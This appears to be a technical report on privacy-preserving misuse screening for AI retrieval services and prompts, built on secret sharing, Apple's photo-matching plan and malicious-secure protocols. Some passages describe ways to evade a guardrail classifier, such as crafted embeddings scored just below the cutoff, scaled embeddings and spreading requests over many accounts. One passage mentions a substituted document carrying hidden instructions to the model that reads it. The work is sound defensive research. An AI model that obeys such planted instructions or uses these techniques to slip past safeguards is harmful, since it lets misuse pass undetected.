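| Only the user learns the flag | Yes | No | If the user shows the query | No | Search results, and privacy if she appeals |
| The provider learns the flag or category | Yes | Yes | If the user or customer shows the query | An account and a flag, but no evidence | Secrecy about the subject of a query |
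| The provider learns that a count has passed a limit | Yes | Yes, after the limit | If the user or customer shows the queries | An account and a warning, but no evidence | Secrecy about a pattern of queries |
| The servers open flagged queries to the provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The full text of every wrongly flagged query |

### A million queries

Suppose users send a million queries, of which 100 are harmful. In Min and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard caught about 61% of attacks and wrongly rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts. At those rates, the result would be:

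| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 61 | about 18,300 |
| Not flagged | 39 | about 981,600 |

One flagged query in 300 is harmful. If the servers opened every flagged query, the provider would read 18,300 harmless queries to find 61 harmful ones. At three minutes each, this would take one reviewer about 23 working weeks. If harmless queries were flagged at random, someone who made 50 of them would have a 60% chance that the provider read at least one.

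These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If 10,000 of the million queries were harmful, a quarter of the flagged queries would be harmful. More than half of the harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, a collection designed to trigger unnecessary refusals. On AlpacaEval, a collection of more ordinary requests, Llama Guard rejected 1.37%, which would mean about 13,700 false flags. The 61% is an average over six kinds of attack, and Llama Guard caught 97% of one kind but only 1.5% of another.

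A second test could greatly reduce the false flags. GradSafe caught 38% of the attacks and wrongly flagged three of the 1,805 harmless prompts. It needs access to a running language model's internals, so a retrieval service would have to use a different second test, but the calculation would be similar. If the two tests made mistakes independently and the servers opened only queries that both flagged, the servers would open 23 harmful queries and about 30 harmless ones.

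But two tests are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If Llama Guard also flagged every harmless query that GradSafe did, the servers would open about 1,700 harmless queries. Three errors are also too few to estimate an error rate reliably. At least 62 of the 100 harmful queries would remain closed.

Counting flags by account works better if a few people send most of the harmful queries. Suppose 10,000 accounts send 100 queries each, and five of those accounts send 20 harmful ones each. An ordinary account would get about two false flags, while each of the five would get about 14. With a limit of ten flags per account, the servers would probably identify four or all five, with about a 15% chance of exposing at least one innocent account.

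This calculation again assumes that errors are random. But a security engineer may ask similar questions all day, so the test would repeat the same mistake. An attacker could also use many accounts, as with rate limits.

### Apple's plan for matching photos

In August 2021, Apple announced a system meant to find known child sexual abuse images among the photos customers uploaded to iCloud Photos, without revealing anything about other photos. It used *threshold private set intersection*, in which two parties compare their lists and one of them can open the matching items only if there are enough matches.

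Every iPhone would store an encrypted list of fingerprints of known images, which the phone could not read. A program called NeuralHash would compute a fingerprint for each photo, designed to stay the same if someone resized or cropped the image. The phone would then create a *safety voucher* with two layers of encryption and upload it with the photo:

- The key to the outer layer depends on the photo's fingerprint and the encrypted list. Apple's server can work out this key only if the photo is on the list.
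- The inner layer contains a low-resolution copy of the photo. Its key is the same for the whole account, and each voucher holds one share of that key.

The shares are points on a curve, as in PRAG. Apple planned a threshold of 30, so its server would need one point from each of 31 matching photos to recover the key. The server could then decrypt the copies of the matching photos, but no others.

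Even below the threshold, the server could see which outer layers it had opened, so the phone would add fake matches to hide the true number. Open Privacy's *A Closer Look at Fuzzy Threshold PSI* points to an analysis that disputes whether this works. Bhowmick and colleagues knew of protocols that hide the matches completely below the threshold, but these did not meet Apple's limits on communication and performance. Two servers with a shared counter avoid the problem because neither operator sees the individual flags.

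Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not abuse images and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed one false match per million photos and set the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. At one false match per million, an account with five million innocent photos would have five false matches on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of more than 30 false matches would be less than one in a hundred trillion.

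Llama Guard's false-flag rate is about 18,000 times the rate Apple assumed. An account with 10,000 harmless prompts would get about 183 false flags, so the limit would have to be nearly 300 flags to be as safe as Apple's. An attacker could send many harmful prompts without reaching it.

Once an account passed Apple's threshold, a second fingerprinting program would check the copies, and then employees would look at them. If the employees confirmed that the images showed abuse, they would disable the account and report it to a child-safety organisation that works with the police.

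### Why Apple gave up

Apple paused the plan after a month of protests and abandoned it in December 2022. In *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, Pitz published an August 2023 letter in which Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision to a child-protection group. Apple had concluded that it could not practically build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users". Neuenschwander warned that scanning for one kind of content could lead to demands to scan for others, such as political activity. He also mentioned that other platforms' systems had wrongly implicated people over ordinary pictures of their babies.

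Apple had tried to prevent such an expansion. An image would go on the list only if child-safety organisations in two jurisdictions had both submitted it. Every phone would have the same list, auditors could check how Apple had assembled it, and Apple promised to refuse any request to add other material.

*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) argued that these safeguards were too weak. Two allied governments, such as those of Russia and Belarus, could submit the same extra images. Apple could also give in to pressure to abandon the two-jurisdiction rule or lower the threshold. It had yielded to governments before, for example by moving Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company.

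Apple's best answer to the risk of tampering was human review. If someone secretly added a protest photo to the list, the reviewers would see that it did not show abuse and would not report the account. A government would have to coerce the reviewers as well. A provider that receives only flags cannot make this check, so a design that better protects users from the provider's staff can also make tampering with the test harder to notice.

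### Which objections apply to prompts

Some of the criticism applies only to phones. Abelson and colleagues worried that scanning software could search files people never intended to share, and that attackers could study the software on their own devices. Outsiders extracted a version of NeuralHash in about two weeks, and within 48 hours of its publication, others had made images that falsely matched. In two-server retrieval, the test runs on the servers and covers only what users send to them.

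The objection to a secret list is even stronger for prompts. An auditor with legal permission can see what an image shows, but nobody can tell from a classifier's 1,024 weights whether it detects questions about weapons or about protests. If the provider splits the weights into shares, it can also replace them without the other server's operator noticing, because the new shares look as random as the old ones.

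This kind of expansion has a precedent. In 2009, China required a program called Green Dam on all PCs sold in the country. Its promoters described it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. With only one more set of weights, a government could find people asking about such a group through a hidden retrieval service. With the document test, labelling more documents as hazardous could have the same effect.

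False alarms are a bigger problem with text than with known images. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns, that the European police agency Europol uses to search messages. They expect a similar search on everyone's phone would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers. It could also unfairly target speakers of smaller languages if its developers had too little ordinary text in those languages.

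### Letting outsiders check the test

Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, responded to criticism of systems like Apple's with three cryptographic additions. Outside groups can certify that they approve the secret list, the operator can prove that a particular lawful image is not on it, and users eventually receive a notice if one of their images caused a false match.

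Certification could work for prompts too. An outside group would examine a classifier and sign a hash of its weights, and the servers would accept only the signed version. But the signature doesn't help if the group misses something. Abelson and colleagues explain that an attacker can alter an abuse image so that its fingerprint also matches a political photo. The group would see an abuse image and approve it as something to detect. An attacker can similarly train a classifier to react to another subject that the group doesn't think to test.

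Proving that something is *not* on the list is much less useful for text, because people can ask the same question in many different ways. A journalists' association could have the servers test 1,000 questions about protests and open the results. This would reveal a classifier that flagged protests in general, but probably not one that flagged only a particular activist's name.

Delayed notices are easier to adapt. The servers could record each query they opened and tell the user after, say, 90 days, unless an investigation was still under way. If hundreds of lawyers received notices, the public would learn that something was wrong, though the notices would not undo the loss of privacy. Scheffler and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot fully settle whether people should trust the list and the software.

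### Fixing in advance what can be opened

The owner of an ordinary decryption key can read everything encrypted for it. *Pre-constrained encryption* builds limits into the key at creation, so even the owner cannot read anything outside those limits.

Bartusek, Garg and colleagues apply this to encrypted messages in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*. If a recipient reports a message that is on a list of illegal content, the operator can find out who first sent it, even after many people have forwarded it. The first sender of any other message stays anonymous, even if the recipient helps the operator. One or more outside authorities approve the list, and users' software can check this approval without seeing the list. Each message carries about 3.5 kilobytes of extra data, which takes tens of milliseconds to create or check.

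Bartusek and colleagues also found a gap in the security proof for Apple's protocol. A dishonest server might have been able to put many more items on the list than the stated maximum. They closed this gap, but their system still fails if the operator and all the authorities are corrupt when they create the key. Nguyen, Susilo and colleagues (2024) criticise the system for exposing a user after one prohibited message, which they consider too strict for everyday use.

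For prompts, the main problem is again rephrasing, because the list contains exact items. Bartusek and colleagues leave adding new items for further discussion, while *Mild Asymmetric Message Franking* (2024) proposes a system that acts only on illegal messages but can do so retrospectively. If new items can apply to old messages, however, users cannot know when they send a message whether someone will later be able to open it. Researchers are still trying to reduce this kind of risk. In *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems* (2026), Wang, Xiang and colleagues warn that platforms could use tracing for mass surveillance of innocent messages.

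The method would work better for a retrieval service's documents than for users' questions, because each document has a fixed number. A key could reveal who had fetched any of the 400 hazardous reports without revealing who had fetched other documents. But it would also expose every engineer who needed those reports for work, and the method would depend on the user's computer correctly reporting which document it was fetching.

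### A second server that can refuse

Apple alone could have sent a new list to every phone, but in two-server retrieval the provider cannot test a query without the second server. That server's operator can therefore refuse to run any test that is not on an approved register. It can also refuse to send its share of a result to anyone except the agreed recipient, and publish how many queries it has helped to open.

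To do this, the second operator has to know which test it is running. If both servers can read the weights, the operator can compare them with the approved version, but a leak would help attackers avoid the test. If the weights are secret, an outside auditor could inspect them, split them and sign each share, but users would then have to trust the auditor as well. The auditor would also have to approve the document labels, since new labels can widen a test without changing the classifier.

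Frequent updates make careful approval difficult. Abelson and colleagues note that lists may need daily updates when people are trying to evade them, as with email spam. The second operator could hardly review a new test properly within an hour, but if it took a month, attackers would have that month to exploit the old test. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk about OpenAI's work on private safeguards, Tetali names software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges for such systems.

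The second operator also needs enough independence to refuse a test. If the provider pays this operator and can replace it at short notice, a refusal may not last long. A fixed contract would help, as would software on the user's computer that stops sending queries if the second operator changes without notice. A government could still order both operators to run a test, especially if they were in the same country. The veto protects users only while the second operator keeps its shares from the provider, because a provider with both sets of shares can run any test.

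## Users who send false inputs or work with one server

The user's own computer makes the embedding, so both operators can run exactly the approved test on the wrong input. Once the computer has split the embedding's 1,024 numbers into shares, the servers cannot tell whether the shares came from a question about explosives or a cake recipe. If the user's software sends the recipe's embedding in place of the question's, the servers will correctly search for it, screen it and find it harmless.

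The system in *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017), which adds up private data from many people's devices, has the same limitation. Its servers can reject a car's report that it is driving at 100,000 km/h, but they cannot tell whether a car that reports 80 km/h is really driving at 120 km/h.

### A correct test on a false embedding

A user who disguises a query by sending the embedding of a recipe gets recipes back. To find useful documents, the user has to send something close to the true embedding, so a classifier that reads the same numbers can still roughly identify the subject. But the user can send any list of numbers, including lists that no real sentence would produce, and may find one that returns the wanted documents while scoring just below the classifier's cutoff. Screening by embedding therefore works better against careless users than against determined ones, though nobody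 seems to have measured how much better.

The count of hazardous documents among the results depends much less on the user's honesty. The servers count entries in the same list that determines which texts the user can fetch, so selecting a hazardous report raises the count no matter which embedding the user sent.

Screening the question's text with a language model is easier to fool, because the user then sends the text and the embedding separately, and the two need not match. The prompt that the user later gives to a language model could differ from both. Min and colleagues avoid this problem because their guardrail and their main model read the same encrypted prompt, so a user who substitutes a harmless prompt gets an answer to that prompt.

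A retrieval service could partly copy this by having the servers compute the embedding themselves from the shares of the text. With a small model such as BERT-base, this would take under a second of computing for a short question, plus about half a minute if the servers were far apart. The servers would then search for the same text they had screened, but the later prompt would still be unchecked.

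### What Ming and colleagues check

The dishonest user in Ming and colleagues' design wants to copy the publisher's collection. They propose five defences:

| Defence | What a dishonest user could do without it |
|---|---|
| A cap on rounds | Try thousands of thresholds and work out how all the scores are distributed |
| A cap on results | Set the threshold so low that all 131,072 documents match |
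| A check that every entry in the final list is 0 or 1 | Make a long list look short |
| Multiplying the texts by the final list | Search for some documents and fetch others |
| A leakage budget for each user | Gather a little information from each of many queries |

The third defence is necessary because the user makes the comparison keys and can build keys that output other numbers. Modulo 97, 96 counts as −1, so the entries 1, 1, 1, 96 and 96 add up to 1, and five selected documents would pass as one. Multiplying a text by −1 doesn't hide it from the user, who can reverse the sign. The servers therefore test every entry with a key from the trusted dealer, which the user cannot manipulate. If any entry fails, they stop and treat the user as malicious. The same check would protect a count of hazardous documents, which a user could otherwise reduce to zero by pairing each 1 with a 96.

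During the earlier rounds, the servers return only a total and do not check the entries that make it up. Ming and colleagues argue that a user gains nothing by manipulating these entries, but their algorithm seems to allow a small gain. Suppose 14 documents score above 0.6875 and another 2,296 score between 0.5 and 0.6875. A user could make keys that output 1 for each document in the first group and 1,000,000 for each in the second. The total would be 2,296,000,014, which reveals both counts in one round.

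The estimate of 221 bits per query assumes that each round reveals only one count. But each of the 13 answers is a 64-bit number, so a cautious estimate would be 832 bits. Even that is far less than the user is entitled to receive. The embeddings of 16 documents alone contain 524,288 bits, by the paper's calculation.

These defences all protect the publisher. Someone planning an attack on a power station may need only two reports, and can fetch them with an ordinary search that stays within every cap and uses hardly any of the budget.

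### Checking an input without seeing it

A server cannot spot an invalid input by looking at its share, because shares of a permitted number look just like shares of a forbidden one. Barnes, Cook and colleagues (2026) note this in *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, a draft internet standard for private statistics. The servers have to test the input together, without revealing anything except whether it is valid.

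One useful test for a retrieval service is whether the embedding has length one, meaning that the squares of its 1,024 numbers add up to one. Without this test, a user could halve every number. The documents would stay in the same order, but the classifier's score would halve and might fall below the cutoff.

The servers could compute the squares with 1,024 Beaver triples. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh found a way to let the user do most of this work and prove that the results are correct. Adapted to the embedding, it would go like this:

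1. The user's computer writes down the two factors of each multiplication, which for a square are the same number twice. It draws one curve through all the first factors and another through all the second factors, and starts each curve at a random height so that it gives nothing away.
2. It multiplies the two curves to get a third, which passes through all 1,024 squares, and sends each server a share of this third curve. The servers can work out their shares of the first two from the embedding and the shared starting heights.
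3. The servers pick a random position and use one secure multiplication to check that the first two curves, multiplied together, equal the third at that position.
4. If they do, the servers read their shares of the squares off the third curve, add them up and test whether the total is one.

If the user gets even one square wrong, the third curve is no longer the product of the other two and can match that product at no more than 2,048 positions. With a 64-bit modulus, the chance that the servers pick one of these positions is about one in nine quadrillion.

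The servers also need to check that each number is between −1 and 1. Otherwise a user could choose huge numbers whose squares wrap around the circle and add up to one. Rounding makes the total slightly inexact, so the last test has to accept a narrow range of totals around one.

Such proofs require little computation or communication. For a survey with 434 true-or-false questions, Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh measured 26 milliseconds of computing on the user's device and less than two milliseconds per submission on the servers, which exchanged only a few hundred bytes. With five servers around the world, their system was 5.7 times slower than one with no privacy, while a version with conventional zero-knowledge proofs was 267 times slower than the system with no privacy.

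A similar test works for the keys of a distributed point function, which a user can send to fetch one record privately. A dishonest user could make keys that select several records. To detect this, the servers choose a random number for each record after they have received the keys:

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random number | 5 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Its square, modulo 97 | 25 | 24 | 12 | 64 |

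The servers add up the random numbers of the selected records, and separately add up their squares. If the keys select only record 3, the totals are 20 and 12, which pass the check because 20 squared is 12 modulo 97. If they select records 2 and 3, the totals are 31 and 36, but 31 squared is 88 modulo 97, not 36, so the servers reject the keys. The servers compute on shares and reveal only the difference between the square of the first total and the second total, which is zero for an honest user.

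Barnes and colleagues include Poplar1, which uses such keys to find strings that many users have submitted. In a retrieval service, the check would let the servers reliably count requests for hazardous reports, because each request could select only one record.

### Proving that an embedding came from a text

None of these tests shows that the embedding was computed from the question. To show that, the user would need a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the user would prove that they know a text that the agreed embedding model turns into the numbers whose shares the servers hold.

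The proof has to cover the splitting as well as the embedding, since a user could otherwise prove that one embedding is correct and send the servers shares of a different one. World, a project that scans people's irises to stop them from signing up twice, has built a program that proves it split an iris code correctly. Least Authority's *MPC Circuit Security Audit Report* (2025) lists two serious kinds of mistake in the program. It computed some shares incorrectly because it mishandled negative values, and a missing range check allowed multiple sign-ups.

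Proving that the embedding model was run correctly takes much longer. In *Jolt Atlas*, Benno, Centelles and colleagues (2026) needed about 38 seconds on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory to prove one run of GPT-2, which has 125 million parameters, about as many as a small embedding model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for a model of the same size and a text of only 16 tokens, using 32 processor threads. GPT-2 Medium, which represents each token with 1,024 numbers, took 222 seconds.

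These systems are inefficient for short questions. In the same tests, lengthening the text from 4 to 32 tokens increased the time only about 1.8-fold, so most of the time for a short question goes into work that hardly depends on its length. The high speeds that other projects report may therefore not apply to short questions. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), for example, proves about 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2, and checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

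Most recent progress concerns the opposite situation, in which a provider with powerful hardware proves to its customers that it ran the promised model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds with one graphics processor. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. It is not zero-knowledge, so it could reveal something about the question. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve's proofs take 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary service takes to read the prompt. If a laptop reached similar ratios with an embedding that takes 0.05 seconds to compute, the proof would take two to five seconds, which many users might accept.

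*V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lets a server prove that it searched a collection correctly, but the proof takes the query's embedding as given. *Atlas* (2026) also proves the search and suggests combining that proof with a separate proof of the model's work.

For now, computing the embedding on shares looks more practical than proving it, at least when the two servers are close together. A proof would need less communication between the servers and leave most of the work to the user's device. Barnes and colleagues mention a third option, running the user's software in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is hardware that can certify which program is running. The service would then trust the hardware's maker to keep users honest.

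Even a perfect proof would show only that the embedding came from some text. To connect it to the later prompt, the user's computer could also send a *commitment*, which fixes the text without revealing it. The model's host would then check that the prompt matches. However, a host that can read the prompt can also screen it directly, and if the user runs the model at home, no host can make the check. The commitment would mainly help when the model itself runs on shares.

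### When a user and one server pool what they know

Ming and colleagues prove that one curious server learns nothing about the documents, and they separately limit what a malicious user can learn. They do not analyse a user and a server working together, and their published algorithm does not seem to withstand such collusion. The attack below follows from the steps they describe, though it is not in their paper.

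In each round, the user's computer makes the comparison keys, so it also chooses the mask that hides the scores. The servers then open the masked scores. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 97, the mask is 70, and server A sees 82, 4, 0 and 75 for four documents. If server A's operator passes these numbers to the user, the user can subtract 70 from each to get the exact scores, which are 12, 31, 27 and 5. Using a separate mask for each score would not prevent this if the user still chose all the masks.

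So one query reveals the scores of all 131,072 documents. Ming and colleagues rejected a simpler design that would have sent these scores to the user, because other researchers had shown that someone can use such scores to reconstruct the data.

The user also chooses the query. If the query's embedding is (1, 0, 0), a document's score is the first number in the document's embedding. A document with the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0 against queries with the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With embeddings of 1,024 numbers, 1,024 such queries reveal the embedding of every document in the collection.

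The length check would not stop these queries, since each has length one. A proof that every embedding came from a text would rule them out, but a user could instead send 1,024 ordinary questions. These would work nearly as well, provided none of their embeddings is a linear combination of the others, because the scores would give enough equations to solve for every document's embedding.

At 0.751 seconds per query, the whole attack would take about 13 minutes of server time. At 300 queries a day, it would finish in less than four days, and its traffic would look like that of a busy law firm. The leakage budget would record about 226,000 bits, or 28 kilobytes, while the attackers obtained 134 million numbers. The customer would appear to the other server's operator to have followed every rule.

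The operator of either server could carry out the attack without an outside accomplice by subscribing under another name. If the provider runs one of the servers, it also decides who gets an account.

The publisher could lose the text of its documents as well as their embeddings, since attackers can often reconstruct text from embeddings. Other users could be harmed too, because an operator that knows the documents' embeddings can use the shared mask to work out the embedding of the lawyer's question.

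The repair for the shared mask would also stop this attack, because the trusted dealer would choose the masks and neither the user nor the operator would know them. This requires a dealer that doesn't collude with them. The publisher would be a natural choice because it has no reason to help anyone copy its own collection.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed their system to keep honest users' data private even if an attacker controls all but one of the servers and any number of other users. But its input checks work only if every server is honest. If a server told a user the random numbers or the random position in advance, the user could build an invalid input that passes the checks.

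## When one server breaks the protocol

A server can alter the result of a search or misuse test that its operator cannot read by changing the numbers it holds. Pentyala and colleagues, like most designers of private model inference, assume this does not happen. But an intruder could cause it without the operator's consent. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an intruder can most easily take over the software around the cryptography, such as the operating system, graphics driver or network software.

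### Shifting a number without reading it

If a server adds a constant to its share, the secret changes by exactly the same constant. Suppose the servers run the linear classifier from the earlier example, which flags scores above 0. With a scale of 10, the harmful question scores 38 and the lawyer's question scores −4. Server A changes its share just before the comparison:

| | Harmful question | Lawyer's question |
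|---|---|---|
| True score | 38 | −4 |
| Server A's share | 61 | 61 |
| Server B's share | 74 | 32 |
| Server A adds | −40 | 10 |
| New score, modulo 97 | −2 | 6 |
| Result | Not flagged | Flagged |

Server A's operator sees 61 in both cases and doesn't know either score. With the real modulus, it doesn't need to, because all possible scores lie close together and a large shift pushes any of them past the cutoff. The operator knows which account sent the query, so it can hide one customer's flags and create flags for another. It can do the same to a shared counter. Adding 20 to its share puts an account over a limit of ten flags, even if the account never triggered the test.

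Server A can distort a search just as easily. It can change its share of one document's score so that the document appears in every customer's results, or in none.

A server that breaks the protocol can also change the text that the user receives. In the earlier XOR example, if server A sends 0100 instead of 0101, the lawyer gets 1100 instead of 1101. An operator that correctly guesses which record she wants can replace the whole record. It XORs the real text with a doctored one, then XORs the result into its answer. Tremblay Thibault warns that a substituted passage could steer a doctor's diagnosis or carry hidden instructions to the language model that reads it.

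### Learning from a failure

In a *selective failure* attack, a server corrupts the computation so that it fails only for certain secrets, and the operator then watches whether it fails.

The shifted score above is one example. Adding 10 creates a flag only if the true score was between −10 and 0. If the service blocks a query from the lawyer that would normally go through, the operator learns that her question scored close to the cutoff.

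The final check in Ming and colleagues' search reveals much more. The servers publish the result of the 0-or-1 test for each entry in the hidden list. Suppose server A adds 1 to its share of every entry:

| Document | True entry | Changed entry | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Valid |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Invalid |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Valid |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | Invalid |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Invalid |

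The invalid entries are exactly the documents the lawyer selected. This attack follows from the published algorithm and would work even with a fresh mask for every entry. The security proof covers only semi-honest servers. Publishing a single result for the whole list would help, but server A could still change one entry at a time to learn whether the lawyer had selected that document, or change the entries for all 400 hazardous reports to learn whether she had selected any of them.

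The operator can attack the delivery of the texts in the same way. If it scrambles its share of document 3 alone, only users who fetch that document receive gibberish. The operator learns who they are by seeing who complains or tries again.

If the publisher signs every text, the user's computer can reject altered ones. But Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Authenticated private information retrieval* that each rejection would confirm the operator's guess about what the user was looking up. A safe design has to reject every change, whichever record the user wanted.

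### Putting a code on every number

The standard repair comes from a protocol called SPDZ. The servers attach a secret-shared *authentication code*, or tag, to every number. Suppose they are about to open a flag whose true value is 1, again modulo 97:

1. The trusted dealer picks a secret key, say 42, and splits it into 15 for server A and 27 for server B. Neither operator knows the key.
2. The tag of a number is the number multiplied by the key, so the flag's tag is 42. Server A holds 64 as its share of the flag and 30 as its share of the tag. Server B holds 34 and 12.
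3. The servers exchange 64 and 34 and find that the flag is 1.
4. Each server multiplies its share of the key by the opened flag and subtracts the result from its share of the tag. Server A gets 30 − 15 = 15, and server B gets 12 − 27 = −15, or 82.
5. The servers exchange commitments to these two numbers and then reveal them. The total is 97, which counts as 0, so they accept the flag.

The commitments stop either server from waiting for the other's number and choosing one that makes the total zero.

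If server A sends 63 instead of 64, the flag opens as 0. The numbers in step 4 are then 30 and 12, which add up to 42, so the servers reject the result. To pass the check, server A would also have had to subtract 42 from its share of the tag, but it doesn't know that number. In general, a server that shifts a value by *δ* must shift the tag by *α·δ*, where *α* is the key. *SoK* (2025), a survey of multiparty protocols, explains that this amounts to guessing the key. The chance of guessing correctly is one in 97 here and about one in 18 quintillion with Ming and colleagues' modulus.

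The numbers must stay tagged throughout the computation. When the servers add two numbers, they also add the tags, and for multiplication the dealer supplies tagged Beaver triples. For the question's embedding, the dealer prepares tagged random numbers and tells the user's computer what they are. The computer subtracts them from the embedding and sends the differences to both servers, which add the differences to their shares of the random numbers.

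A search opens millions of masked numbers, and the servers can check them in one batch. They multiply each number's check by a random factor and add up the results. They choose the factors only after opening all the numbers, because a server that knew the factors earlier could make two errors that cancel out. Xue and colleagues put the chance that a false number passes this check at less than two divided by the modulus.

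The servers must finish this check before they open the final result or act on it. Otherwise, a server could shift a score, see whether a flag appeared, and learn something about the question before anyone noticed the change. When the check comes first, practically every change stops the computation regardless of the question, so the stop reveals nothing about it.

The simple version of the code needs a prime modulus, such as the one Ming and colleagues use. It fails with 2⁶⁴, the modulus Pentyala and colleagues use. A server that shifts a number by 2⁶³ must shift the tag by 0 if the key is even or 2⁶³ if it is odd, so a guess is right half the time. *SoK* describes a different construction for moduli like 2⁶⁴.

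Tags roughly double the data, so the triples for one query with 131,072 documents would grow from about three gigabytes per server to more than six, unless the servers shared masks across documents. The comparison keys also need a second output for the tag. In Ming and colleagues' system, the user's computer makes most of these keys, but to produce the second output it would need the authentication key, which a dishonest user could pass to a server. The dealer would have to make the comparison keys instead, as it would to repair the shared mask.

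### What the codes leave unsolved

This protection is called *security with abort*. Honest parties either get the correct result or stop. A cheating server can still block all results by sending a wrong number in every query.

A server that breaks the protocol may also learn the result before it stops. Suppose both operators are meant to learn a flag, and Server B's operator publishes how many flagged queries it has helped to open. If Server B sends its share first, Server A's operator can read the flag and then stop the protocol. Server B's operator sees only a failed query, so it doesn't know to include that query in its count.

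The check also does not identify the cheater. In the example, the total of 42 instead of 0 could also have come from a wrong number sent by server B. *Blockchain-Enabled Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Group Purchasing for Energy Plans* (2025), which applies SPDZ to group electricity purchasing, describes both problems as fundamental when dishonest parties may be in the majority. Two servers cannot settle this by majority vote, because each can blame the other.

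If both servers had signed their messages and the dealer had kept its random numbers, an investigator could replay a query to find which server broke the protocol. But replaying a user's query would expose their question. It would be safer to send test queries from ordinary-looking accounts and replay only those.

The dealer is another weak point, because a tag shows only that a number has not changed since the dealer issued it. In the earlier multiplication of 5 and 7, if the dealer gives the product of its helpers as 70 instead of 69, with a valid tag, the servers get 36 instead of 35, and the check passes. The servers can catch such errors by using up a second triple to test the first, which adds preparation. This test does not help if the dealer gives the authentication key to one of the servers, which can then forge any tag.

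### Who gets the blame

When an entry in the final list fails its test, Ming and colleagues' servers "frame the user as malicious and abort". This makes sense under their assumption that both servers follow the protocol, because then only the user can cause the failure. But if server A adds 1 to a selected document's entry, the servers will blame the lawyer. After a few such queries, she would look like someone repeatedly trying to break into the publisher's collection. Server B's operator would have no evidence that she wasn't, and could honestly support a ban.

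Authentication codes make it possible to assign blame more fairly. If the dealer makes the comparison keys, the user can no longer produce an invalid entry (anything other than 0 or 1), so an invalid entry points to a server or the dealer. The user can still send an embedding of the wrong length. When the length is wrong, the servers should check the authentication tags first. If the tags are wrong, one of the servers has changed something, and nobody should blame the user. If the tags are right, the user's software almost certainly sent a bad embedding, provided the dealer is honest. The user's computer should also sign what it sends, so that a server cannot replace the message and blame the user.

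Even then, a bad embedding may come from a software bug. It is a reason to reject the query and perhaps to contact the customer, but it is not evidence of misuse.

### Checking the delivery of a document

Colombo and colleagues found a low-overhead way to protect two-server private information retrieval (PIR). Both servers store the same records. They hash each record, then repeatedly combine the hashes in pairs until only one remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and the last hash is its *root*.

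Each record comes with the hashes needed to recompute the root from it. With four records, record 3 comes with the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. With 131,072 documents, each record needs 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash.

The user's computer asks both servers for the root and stops if the two roots differ. If at least one server is honest, a root that both send must be correct. The computer then fetches the record and its hashes together. A dishonest server can only shift this answer by a constant, and any shift produces a record and hashes that no longer match the root. The computer rejects the shifted answer whichever record the user wanted, so the server learns nothing from the rejection.

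Colombo and colleagues tested this with a directory of 3.5 million public encryption keys, about three gigabytes. A lookup took 1.11 seconds with the protection and 1.10 seconds without it. Across their tests, the protection increased the servers' computation by a factor of less than 2.7 and the traffic by a factor of less than 1.8. The published program, dedis' *Authenticated PIR*, carries a warning that it is not ready for production use.

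They also protect queries that count matching records. The user's computer picks a secret random number and asks for both the count and the count multiplied by that number. The same idea could protect the totals in Ming and colleagues' search. If 14 documents reach the threshold and the secret number is 42, the servers should return 14 and 6, because 14 × 42 is 588, which is 6 modulo 97. If one server raises the count to 19 but the second number isn't 22, the user's computer detects the mismatch. This would catch a changed total, but not a document's score that a server had changed before the count.

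The document check would work for Spruce, whose servers store identical encrypted texts, but not for Ming and colleagues' system, where each server stores a different share and answers a separate one-server request. A server in that system can still scramble its share of a single document and wait for a rejection. Tremblay Thibault's slower one-server protocol prevents this by having the server prove that it used the agreed database. The user's computer checks the proof before decrypting the answer, so its reaction depends only on whether the proof is valid, which the server already knows.

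None of these checks can tell whether the search chose the right documents, or whether a misuse test ran correctly.

### Checking a model or a whole search

*SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) extends authentication codes to machine-learning models that run on shares. Its dealer issues tagged comparison keys as well as tagged random numbers, so a server cannot change the result of a nonlinear step without detection. The same approach could protect a screening model that processes the hidden text of a question. SHARK requires an honest dealer and does not check that the user sent the right text.

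Xue and colleagues used their own performance model, rather than measurements of SHARK, to estimate the requirements of a system of this kind. In their model, one run of BERT-base would need 37.6 gigabytes of prepared material and take 43.9 seconds over a local network, compared with 17.1 gigabytes and 18.8 seconds for a system that assumes honest servers. Distributing the prepared material would take 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds, and a service could do this before the query arrives.

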